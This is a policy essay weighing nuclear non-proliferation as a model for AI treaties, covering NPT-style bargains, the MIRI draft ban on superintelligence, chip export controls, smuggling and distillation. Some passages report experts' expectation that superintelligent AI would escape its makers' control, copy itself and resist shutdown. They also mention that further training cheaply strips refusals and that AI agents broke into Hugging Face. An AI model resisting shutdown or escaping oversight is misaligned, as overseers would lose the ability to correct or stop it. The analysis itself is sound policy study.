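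Stafford and Trager see the NPT as a real case of countries agreeing not to build weapons in exchange for help with civilian technology. In their account, the nuclear powers offered this help because several countries could have built a bomb within about a decade and would not sign the treaty without it. The evidence is mixed, though. Some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help become more likely to seek weapons, and at least one scholar denies that the United States ever meant the treaty as a trade.

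A laggard might object more basically that, although the deal benefits it well while it waits, the leader keeps the decisive discovery and the laggard suffers the consequences of losing from then on. The model does not go beyond that point. A government that expects superintelligence to put it at another country's mercy will want to know what happens after the discovery before it agrees to wait.

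The proposals combine the three nuclear elements differently:

| Proposal | Restricted inputs | Inspections | Benefits in return for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT+ (Emery-Xu and colleagues) | Chips, through export controls | Light among the leaders, with checks on goods going elsewhere | Economic help and access through an API |
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Chips and rented computing, which non-members lose | Experts and fellow members check each state's regulation | Subsidised models, computing capacity, training or cash |
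| Non-proliferation to rogue actors (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Chips, under licence | Visits and cameras confirm where the chips are | Legitimate buyers keep their supply |
| Knowledge sharing (Stafford and Trager) | Not part of the model | Helpful, but not always necessary | The leader's older discoveries |
| An IAEA for AI (Altman) | Not the main instrument | International checks above a capability threshold | Not the main instrument |

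### What Brazil would be signing

Brazil objected to this kind of bargain in the NPT, which it called discriminatory, and joined only in 1998, thirty years after the treaty opened for signature. It still enriches uranium, under safeguards.

Suppose an AI treaty modeled on NPT+ allowed only a handful of states to train models above a certain compute threshold. Brazil would promise to stay below that threshold. It would register its large chip clusters, admit inspectors, and stop its companies from reselling chips to outsiders. It could still train smaller models and run other people's.

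For now, Brazil would be giving up little, because it is unlikely to build the most advanced models soon. Its national AI plan, announced in 2024, came to about 23 billion reais (roughly $4 billion) over four years, less than each of the largest American technology companies now spends on data centres in a typical month. Most signatories of the NPT in 1968 likewise renounced weapons they were unlikely to build soon. Brazil would be giving up more if cheaper training methods later brought advanced models within its reach and the treaty still forbade them.

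In exchange, Brazil could choose from a list like O'Keefe's: subsidised use of the best models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity to run them, training for its own specialists, or cash. A Brazilian hospital could use a model to help with diagnosis without Brazil owning it. Brazil would also know that Argentina had made the same promise. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that smaller powers that arm on their own tend to start races with one another and end up less secure.

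Brazil might also sign because the alternative could be worse. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule on exports of advanced chips and model weights. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the rule divided the world into close allies with almost no restrictions, arms-embargoed countries that already could not buy the chips, and a large middle category. Brazil and India were in the middle category, with limits on what they could buy and no vote on the rule. The rule also had critics in Washington. Turkel, in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*, objected that export controls should constrain adversaries, not allies. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect, but another government could bring it back. A treaty would at least give Brazil something in return for accepting limits that it might face anyway.

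The United States has its own reasons to fund other countries' access to AI. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that it help them get useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for advanced computing of their own, and lists Brazil among the partners to seek.

Brazil's promise would be hard to take back, while a foreign company could switch off an API in an afternoon. O'Keefe wants benefits that a country can't keep if it breaks the agreement, which argues against handing over weights or large numbers of chips. Stafford and Trager's result suggests nearly the opposite, that the weaker party needs to keep some ability to resume racing or the stronger one will stop delivering. Both conditions are reasonable but hard to meet together. API access is closer to the cash payments in Stafford and Trager's model than to the shared knowledge. The NPT resolved this conflict in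 favour of the recipients, who kept their reactors and enrichment plants.

Brazil would also be bargaining while far behind the leaders. In the model, a leader shares with a distant laggard only if it is worried enough about the accidents the laggard might cause. Brazil's best argument may therefore be that an amateurish Brazilian project could endanger everyone, which would be awkward for its government to say. It would do better to insist on data centres on its own soil, supply contracts that run for many years, and a right to resume training if the supply stopped. Signing looks sensible on those terms, but Brazil would be giving up too much if all it got in return was a promise of API access.

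### The complaint about two classes of state

India could ask for more than Brazil, and it has refused a bargain like this before. In 1965 it helped persuade the UN General Assembly that a non-proliferation treaty should have "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. It decided the NPT lacked that balance and stayed out. After India's nuclear tests in 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid".

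Part of the complaint is that the disarmament pledge in Article VI has achieved so little. If an AI treaty promised future benefits, or future restraint by the leading AI states, other countries would be right to ask for specific dates.

Restricting AI could hold back economic development much more than restricting nuclear technology did. A country without enrichment plants can still buy electricity, reactors and medical isotopes, but AI may affect nearly every industry. O'Keefe worries that the first countries to develop it could take an outsized share of the gains and make it harder for others to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that if the chips an economy needs are also good enough for building advanced AI, restricting them will be "difficult or impossible". Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, add that rivals can't be expected to see a proposal as fair if it locks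 in one nation's technological lead.

Supporters of a limited-spread agreement reply that the inequality already exists. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the cost of advanced AI has left small nations at the mercy of larger ones, regardless of the law. Without a treaty, poorer countries would still have no leading laboratories and would have no claim on anyone else's. This argument is strong if the benefits promised under a treaty arrive. O'Keefe concedes that many people in the Global South think the IAEA's programmes have fallen short of their aspirations, and he wants the recipients to lead the writing of the benefit-sharing commitments. He also expects competition from China, which may offer technology with fewer conditions.

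The other reply is that membership could be open. Chips for Peace would admit most states that accept its rules, and a member that met the safety standards could in principle build advanced AI itself, whereas the NPT doesn't let new states join its recognized nuclear-weapon states. This would remove the insult of permanent exclusion, although the United States and its allies would still control the chips.

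Benefit sharing addresses the economic complaint better than the political one. A Brazilian farmer loses little by using a foreign model, but the Indian army would be foolish to depend on one. India's history also suggests that a state can benefit from holding out. Foreign suppliers largely cut off nuclear trade with it after its first nuclear test in 1974. In 2008, however, the main exporting countries exempted it from their usual conditions, which gave it access to civilian nuclear trade without joining the treaty or giving up its weapons.

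Open membership also has risks. If India qualified to build the most advanced AI, Brazil, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia would want to qualify too, and each new member would be another place where an accident or a theft could happen. The NPT+ proposal keeps membership small for that reason, while conceding that there is "probably no way to avoid a stratified international system" if only some countries may have the technology.

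## The case for a worldwide ban on superintelligence

Supporters of a universal ban want nobody to build superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely, which may take decades. They expect superintelligence to escape the control of whoever builds it, so it hardly matters to them whether the builder is a responsible government or a reckless one. They therefore reject the assumption behind a limited-spread agreement that somebody will have the most advanced AI.

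A ban on superintelligence now has some support in legislatures. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports bills in the United States and Britain. In September 2026 more than 70 members of the British parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the ban that their colleague Alex Sobel had proposed. The government replied that this was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Support crosses party lines. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban, points out in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both called for a prohibition in 2025.

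### Why the ban would have to cover everyone

Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the aims its makers choose. Engineers can't read a model's weights well enough to predict what it will do in a new situation. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent. Scher and colleagues think even that risk is far too high to accept, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely.

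They also estimate that a partial halt would achieve little. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky says that shutting down 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of the victims, because the remaining researchers would reach superintelligence anyway. Even if only Iceland allowed the work, he says, its data centres would be enough to kill everyone. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who also worked on disarmament, is more hopeful about national action. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), he wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition for a global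 ban.

Browne also argues that a trustworthy owner would not solve the problem, because he expects superintelligent AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, to be able to improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. If he is right, five recognised owners would create five chances of disaster, and a club like NPT+ would offer no protection. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully defend their view of how hard it will be to control such AI.

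### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published the most detailed proposal in November 2025. Their draft has fifteen articles and a commentary. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which Miotti co-wrote, had already proposed a moratorium on training above a set amount of computing.

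Article I of the MIRI draft commits each member not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so. Article IV turns this into limits on training:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it, and developers may use only listed techniques |
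| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving vehicles |
| Further training of an existing model | Forbidden above 10²³ |

The cap of 10²⁴ operations is deliberately below the current level, to leave a margin for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed it by mid-2025, though their owners could go on running them. As a precedent, the commentary cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the great naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

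Under Articles V to VII, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a registered and monitored facility. The H100 is a common Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Owners could still keep their chips and use them remotely.

The number 16 follows from the training limits. Under realistic but favourable conditions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. An unregistered cluster of that size could therefore reach the monitored range, at 10²² operations, in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the ban, at 10²⁴. Officials would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. They would then use inspectors, cameras and power measurements to check that the chips were running old models and not training new ones, which would work only if inspectors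 can tell the difference.

Article VIII restricts research, a step that Scher and colleagues call "normally a bad idea". The restrictions cover better methods of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and more efficient chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish research that the agreement's officials classed as banned. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

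Better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without telling anyone. Regulators could keep lowering the cap, but eventually they would have to police home computers. A ban that lasts for decades therefore depends on limiting research at least as much as on controlling chips.

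Article IX would have officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Their nuclear precedents include the American "born secret" rule of 1946, which makes weapon-design information secret even when a private citizen works it out, and a centre set up in 1994 that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

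The United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council governing the agreement, and each could veto decisions by the council's technical staff. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government is worried enough to sign, and that the plan would give up America's lead. They sketch a gradual route that starts with joint declarations and hotlines, then adds advance notice of large training runs and trials of monitoring, and ends with the full agreement. Governments might lift the ban once researchers had a years-long record of solving the problem of control.

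### From a complaint to an airstrike

Enforcement begins with a complaint. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If that fails, the Executive Council can order an inspection of a suspected site, and the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours. The Council can then demand closer monitoring, make the offender surrender hardware or call for sanctions.

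Article XII allows "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. These could target members, former members or states that never joined. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and other members would agree not to treat the attack as aggression. Miotti's essay mentions only export controls, sanctions and cooperation between intelligence services.

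Yudkowsky defends the threat of force by comparing it with law. The state uses force against people who refuse to pay taxes, but everyone knows the rule and can avoid the force by paying. He wants force under a ban to be just as "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". If North Korea built a secret data centre, the great powers would tell it to shut the site down or they would destroy it with conventional weapons. He wants them to announce this policy in advance because wars have started when a leader misjudged what others would do, as Saddam Hussein did over Kuwait in 1990.

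He used the same reasoning against private violence after somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Attacking one executive or company would be wrong, and it could not stop AI because the others would continue. Stopping AI would require a rule that applies everywhere.

Article XII fits this ideal badly. Yudkowsky wants force to come from a short list of known sources, but the article lets any member attack on what it considers credible evidence, and the Executive Council reviews the attack only afterwards. A member could bomb a neighbour's data centre on a mistaken tip. The Council also orders special inspections by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of a secret site of its own. The other would then have to rely on its spies and on the threat of acting alone, which might not work.

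### What supporters take from nuclear history

Yudkowsky's main lesson from nuclear non-proliferation is that states can restrain themselves without a world government. In the 1940s and 1950s, some people thought only a global dictatorship could keep every country from getting the bomb. They were wrong; the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons despite hating each other. This is a fair answer to anyone who says a ban must mean tyranny, although the non-proliferation regime never tried to stop the superpowers from building nuclear weapons.

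Some critics call a ban unrealistic. Miotti replies that people once said the same about nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the NPT does not prohibit the use of nuclear weapons, and it came into force only in 1970, 25 years into that period. The absence of nuclear war is therefore much weaker evidence of what a treaty can achieve than of the effects of deterrence and the taboo on nuclear use.

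Browne is less impressed by the same eighty years because he thinks the world avoided nuclear disaster through diplomacy, luck and sometimes very narrow margins. He doesn't expect to be so lucky with AI. He also notes that before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists calculated whether the blast could ignite the atmosphere and found this extraordinarily unlikely. AI scientists have no such reassuring calculation. Browne's argument is stronger than Miotti's because it doesn't depend on the NPT having worked.

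Supporters also see a precedent for monitoring. Miotti argues that advanced AI, like a nuclear bomb, needs a large industry that others can trace. The Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates using free satellite images. Scher and colleagues add that the IAEA already has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. Miotti expects AI development to become harder to trace, perhaps within a few years, as algorithms and chips improve. He takes that as a reason to hurry, but it is also a reason to doubt a ban without research limits, and his essay doesn't propose any.

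As a precedent for enforcing a ban by force, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 (*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on their book's website). Scher and colleagues add the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges. These cases show that states have been willing to attack suspected weapons programmes. But unlike the MIRI draft, the NPT has no clause authorising such attacks, and Israel, which struck Iran nine days before the Americans did, has never joined the NPT.

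### A treaty with no permitted owners

The NPT and the draft ban share some wording, but they do different jobs:

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may have the forbidden technology | Five recognised states | No state |
| What the strongest states give up | Passing nuclear weapons to others | Training more advanced AI themselves |
| Activity short of the forbidden technology | A right to peaceful nuclear energy, under inspection for non-nuclear states | Members may run AI chips, under inspection and within the caps |
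| Leaving | Three months' notice, and the state keeps its facilities | Twelve months' notice, and the state gives up or disables its large chip clusters |
| Force against violators | No clause authorises it | Permitted as a last resort |

The NPT and the proposed superintelligence treaty also differ in how much failure is tolerable. Four countries besides the five the NPT recognises have nuclear weapons, and the world has survived, which may be a respectable record for an agreement meant to limit the spread of a weapon. Scher and colleagues cite the same four countries as the reason their treaty has to be stricter. They think one superintelligence anywhere would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so by their standard even one exception would mean the treaty had failed.

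The draft treaty has one advantage over the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which it resembles more than it does the NPT. Nobody has a superintelligence yet, so no state would have to destroy an arsenal. Scher and colleagues cite the ban on blinding laser weapons as a case where governments acted early. But those weapons were easy to give up because armies had plenty of others, whereas AI companies and their governments expect enormous profits from the work the draft treaty would stop.

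Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the profits are an illusion. A bomb can give its owner power over enemies, but they expect a superintelligence to kill its owner too, so any leader who understood this would want to sign a treaty. They concede that a reckless state might gamble if it saw a 95 percent chance of great power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. This weakens the argument that a 10 percent risk should be enough, because a risk that size may well justify a ban but wouldn't remove the temptation to cheat. That temptation would disappear only if leaders thought disaster was nearly certain, which many experts don't believe.

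Like the NPT, the draft creates two classes of state, though on a different basis. India would be under the same limits as the United States, which removes its old complaint about who may own the technology. But only the Executive Council could amend the agreement, and India would have no vote unless the United States and China admitted it to the Council.

### What exactly would be illegal?

The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI whose thinking is so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for this ability before training a model, and testing afterwards could be fatal. The draft therefore bases its working prohibitions on things officials can count or list, such as computing operations, chips and research topics. Under Article II, unauthorised work above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer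 intended.

This approach will sometimes forbid a harmless large model, and it may allow a dangerous small one trained with a clever new method. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Arms control has used rough measures before. A 1974 treaty capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons to hinder work on larger warheads.

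Defining the danger by a system's traits may make a ban too broad. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, according to the American bill's own sponsors, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Scher and colleagues similarly worry that their definition of AI may be broad enough to include spellcheckers. But if they confined it to today's methods, developers could look for others that the treaty didn't mention.

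It is also unclear what to do about existing models. The draft lets them run because Scher and colleagues judged, in August 2025, that using them would do little to bring superintelligence closer. In June 2026 Miotti wrote that companies were cutting people out of AI development. If models can do much of that work, a treaty would have to forbid some uses of existing AI as well as new training. Scher and colleagues accept that this would require more invasive controls.

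Negotiators wouldn't need to settle all of this before they began. The Americans and Soviets settled the NPT's inspections article late, and individual countries then worked out the details with the IAEA. The MIRI draft likewise leaves much to technical staff. In an emergency, their director could change the training caps immediately, and the change could last up to thirty days without the Council's approval. But the NPT's negotiators could leave details for later because everyone knew what a nuclear explosion was. Governments signing an AI ban would be letting others decide what they had promised not to build, and a government without a seat on the Council could have a model banned just as it was about to train it.

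## The case that AI is the wrong kind of technology for this treaty

Many critics of an AI treaty accept that the NPT worked but attribute its success to physical facts about uranium and plutonium that don't hold for AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, make this case in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI has uses almost everywhere, unlike nuclear technology, which has only a few. They also argue that AI needs no ingredient that some countries can deny to others, and that its strategic value rises gradually as it improves, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't.

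The claim about ingredients is the easiest to test, because the United States has spent four years trying to keep advanced chips from China.

### One model, many uses

Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so most countries could accept the NPT's controls without much disruption to their economies. Similar controls on AI could be more disruptive, because AI may end up in nearly every trade. Horowitz and Kahn add that AI isn't itself a weapon, only one of many things that could help a country build terrible ones. More physics doctorates would help too, and nobody regulates those like weapons. That comparison is a little glib, because AI can be copied far faster than physicists can be trained.

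In *AI and the A-bomb*, an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that nuclear technology has a hard line between civil and military use, while AI does not. A power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, two steps that they say have no peaceful purpose. But an AI model that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

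Klyman and Piliero exaggerate how clear the line is between civilian and military nuclear technology. France reprocesses spent fuel commercially, and some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium. But their argument still holds. Reactor fuel at 4 percent uranium-235 can't explode, and anyone who wants to make a bomb from it has to run it through many more centrifuges, which takes time and gives inspectors something to find. To switch an AI model from a harmless use to a dangerous one, a user only has to type a different question. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Klyman and Piliero point out that further training removes those refusals cheaply.

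This is a serious problem for any bargain modelled on Article IV, which promises peaceful technology in return for restraint. A government that shares the weights of an excellent medical model with another country may also be sharing much of what it meant to withhold. Providing access through an API instead avoids some of this problem.

### Can anyone withhold the chips?

Horowitz and Kahn call the non-proliferation regime "essentially an export cartel", which works only while its members control something that others can get only from them. They think AI has no equivalent. Afina and Lewis (2023) argue similarly in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, an article for the London think tank Chatham House, that inspectors can detect even tiny traces of nuclear material, whereas AI is mostly software.

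Horowitz and Kahn say that nuclear technology depends on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials. That isn't quite right, because uranium is about as common in the earth's crust as tin, and countries on several continents mine it. The industrial ability to enrich uranium or produce plutonium is what's scarce. Advanced chips are similar, since silicon is abundant but very few companies can turn it into an AI chip. Klyman and Piliero concede that both technologies need finite physical inputs.

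Nuclear exporters had to organise before they could use this scarcity. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Over the next two years West Germany agreed to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing plants, and France agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, which it never completed. The main exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and published common rules in 1978. These exporters became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Its rules are not legally binding and are separate from the NPT, but they make it harder for a buyer to play one seller off against another.

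The United States and a few allies have a similar hold over AI chips, and it has worked so far. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Feith cites a starker estimate, that in 2026 Huawei will produce 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States. Export controls also limit Huawei's supply of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

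Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate how much power a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia could use. From this and chip sales, they estimated that the site has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though the true figure could be between 36,000 and 141,000. The site is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

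So Horowitz and Kahn go too far when they say AI has no input that countries can withhold. They are more convincing when they say the advantage is temporary and Chinese companies have every reason to catch up. The sellers may also give up the advantage by exporting chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

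The American lead over China is much smaller in models than in chips. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has roughly seven times China's computing capacity, but that its best laboratories are only six to nine months ahead.

### Smugglers and rented computers

Nuclear technology has been smuggled in similar ways. In the early 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of a uranium enrichment company. He went home with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers, and helped Pakistan build its enrichment programme. His network then sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. It used front companies, a factory in Malaysia and shipments through Dubai until 2003, when American and British intelligence arranged for a ship carrying parts to Libya to be intercepted.

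American prosecutors describe similar methods in recent chip cases. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) lists companies that appeared legitimate, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that in December 2026 prosecutors charged a Chinese electronics executive who had allegedly worked on behalf of the company Megaspeed. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports prosecutors' allegation that the smugglers used replica servers to pass American inspections after the real ones had left for China.

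AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* reports that the chairman of a House committee on China described one case, worth $2.5 billion, as potentially the largest export control violation in American history. At 2025 prices, $2.5 billion would buy at most about 80,000 H100s, roughly the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. That many chips would matter a great deal to a Chinese laboratory, but they are only about half a percent of what the United States is expected to produce in 2026.

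Chip controls can tolerate more leakage than nuclear controls if their purpose is to preserve a lead. Eight kilograms of stolen plutonium is enough for a bomb, whereas someone who smuggles a thousand chips can run many models but can't compete with the leading laboratories.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which until recently was a bigger gap in the controls. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that cites the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 capacity is about twelve times that of the Inner Mongolian site.

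In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the chip controls (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, and linked data centres count as one. Data centres already providing that much have 90 days to get a licence, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

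The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. Brazil therefore faces new limits even without a treaty.

Renting chips has no good nuclear counterpart. A country can pay a foreign company to enrich its uranium, but the company knows how enriched the uranium is before shipping it. A cloud provider may not know what its customer is training, and the customer can download the finished weights.

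### Copies, cheaper training and borrowed answers

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Klyman and Piliero noted in 2024 that many models only one generation behind the best were freely available. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists known for doubting claims about imminent superintelligence, put the delay in availability at "at most a few months", counting both open weights and API access, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. Bresnick points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (2026) that data centres built with American chips also help Chinese models spread.

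Downloadable models have no nuclear counterpart. Khan's customers bought drawings, which are as easy to copy as weights, but they still had to build an industry. Iran received its first centrifuge designs in 1987 and didn't enrich uranium to reactor grade until 2006. Libya spent years buying parts and never got an enrichment plant running. Someone who downloads a model needs only enough chips to run it, and the developer can't take it back. The American government seems to have given up on controlling weights for now, since the November rule abolished the export category that the Biden administration had created for them.

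More efficient training also weakens chip controls, because a given level of ability takes fewer chips each year. Uranium enrichment became more efficient too, when centrifuges replaced an older method that used roughly fifty times as much electricity, and centrifuge plants were easier to hide. But that was one big change over several decades.

Chip controls can slow a rival down, but as training gets cheaper, they can't hold it below a fixed level of ability for long. The leaders may still keep their advantage, because they can use the same savings to build something better.

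A laboratory short of chips can also use a rival's model to train its own. In this technique, called distillation, developers send a strong "teacher" model large numbers of questions and train a weaker "student" model to imitate its answers. The student gains much of the teacher's ability with far less computing power. Just Security calls the technique well established and often legitimate, but argues that Chinese laboratories have used it on an industrial scale against American companies. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes such campaigns as part of China's effort to overcome its shortage of computing power.

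Distillation lets a customer use a model's answers to train a partial copy of it, whereas buying electricity from a reactor doesn't give the buyer a reactor. Nuclear history does have a partial counterpart in India's 1974 test, when a country used peaceful assistance for a purpose the supplier hadn't intended. Distillation is a real problem for the API access that NPT+ would offer, because every customer could copy some of what it had promised not to build. The owner could limit how many questions each customer asks, but that would make the access less useful to honest customers.

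Anthropic, which sells models that compete with Chinese ones, wants Washington to tighten chip controls and disrupt distillation. The gain may be modest. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind under the combined pressure. Horowitz and Kahn describe export controls as a way to gain time, which a government then has to use well. This description fits the evidence better than their claim that there is nothing to withhold.

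### How much does a small lead matter?

Even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position in the world. Horowitz and Kahn cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2025, which were meant to keep it from getting one. They argue that AI is more like the combustion engine, because its value depends on how well it performs. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a Stanford security centre, compares AI's harms to the uncertain, cascading effects of a nuclear winter rather than the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack, and gives disinformation and political polarisation as examples.

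If AI improves gradually, any treaty limit, such as the training caps in the MIRI draft, has to be a more or less arbitrary point on a scale.

Whether chip controls are useful depends on what governments fear. If they fear falling behind a rival, a nine-month lead has some value. If they fear a particular ability, such as guiding an amateur through making a dangerous virus, a nine-month delay matters much less because others will soon have that ability too. Chip controls therefore suit great-power rivalry better than non-proliferation, although advocates of an AI treaty usually cite them as the equivalent of controls on uranium.

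Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence could make AI an all-or-nothing technology by giving its creator a lasting advantage, but they call the idea "ambiguous and unproven". Supporters of a universal ban base their whole case on a similar threshold, though they expect crossing it to be catastrophic. The objection that AI is a matter of degree is therefore stronger against a treaty covering today's models than against a ban on superintelligence. Cheaper training and copied weights are problems for both.

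### Does keeping AI scarce make people safer?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that non-proliferation would make society more brittle. If safety depends on keeping powerful models away from most people, a single leak or cheaper training method can defeat it, and people will have neglected their other defences. Thousands of products would also depend on the same few models, so a flaw in one model could affect them all. They compare this to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many people used Windows. They add that only researchers inside a handful of companies would have enough access to study the models' safety.

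They would rather build resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it. Governments could require companies to report serious AI incidents and protect whistle-blowers. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen their orders more carefully, which would make it harder to build a biological weapon with or without help from AI. Schools, hospitals and power grid operators could use AI to find weaknesses in their own computers.

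They also compare AI with encryption. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Encryption is a better precedent for model weights than uranium is. Their claim that nobody had to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years is less convincing, because suppliers tightened their rules after India's test and again in 1992, after inspectors had uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq.

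A government can restrict AI and build resilience at the same time, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. For example, a government could delay the release of a model that is very good at hacking while hospitals fix their software. The brittleness argument is strongest against a government that only restricts AI.

The argument also depends on people being able to survive AI's harms and learn from them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that anyone who expects superintelligence will find non-proliferation appealing, "possibly even a necessary one". They also admit that some of their proposals, including the release of open models, might make a superintelligence harder to control. Their view that automated bug-hunting tends to favour defenders looks less certain since AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, though one incident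 doesn't settle the question.

### Aviation, medicines and rules of conduct

These critics mostly want AI governance, but based on models other than the treaty. Horowitz and Kahn recommend working through the bodies that already oversee products, banks and weapons, and setting AI-specific standards. Their examples include the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Telecommunication Union and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Afina and Lewis also like the FDA's approach, in which a company would release an AI product in stages after audits and risk assessments. They also suggest an international scientific body inspired by the UN's climate panel.

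Civil aviation shows how this could work. Governments agree on safety standards through ICAO, and national regulators apply them to airlines and aircraft. ICAO can't ground a plane, but a country can refuse entry to aircraft that don't meet the standards. Airlines want to fly abroad, so their governments have a strong reason to comply. If large markets admitted only certified AI models, developers would have a similar reason to meet a shared standard, and nobody would have to stop Brazil or India from building models of their own.

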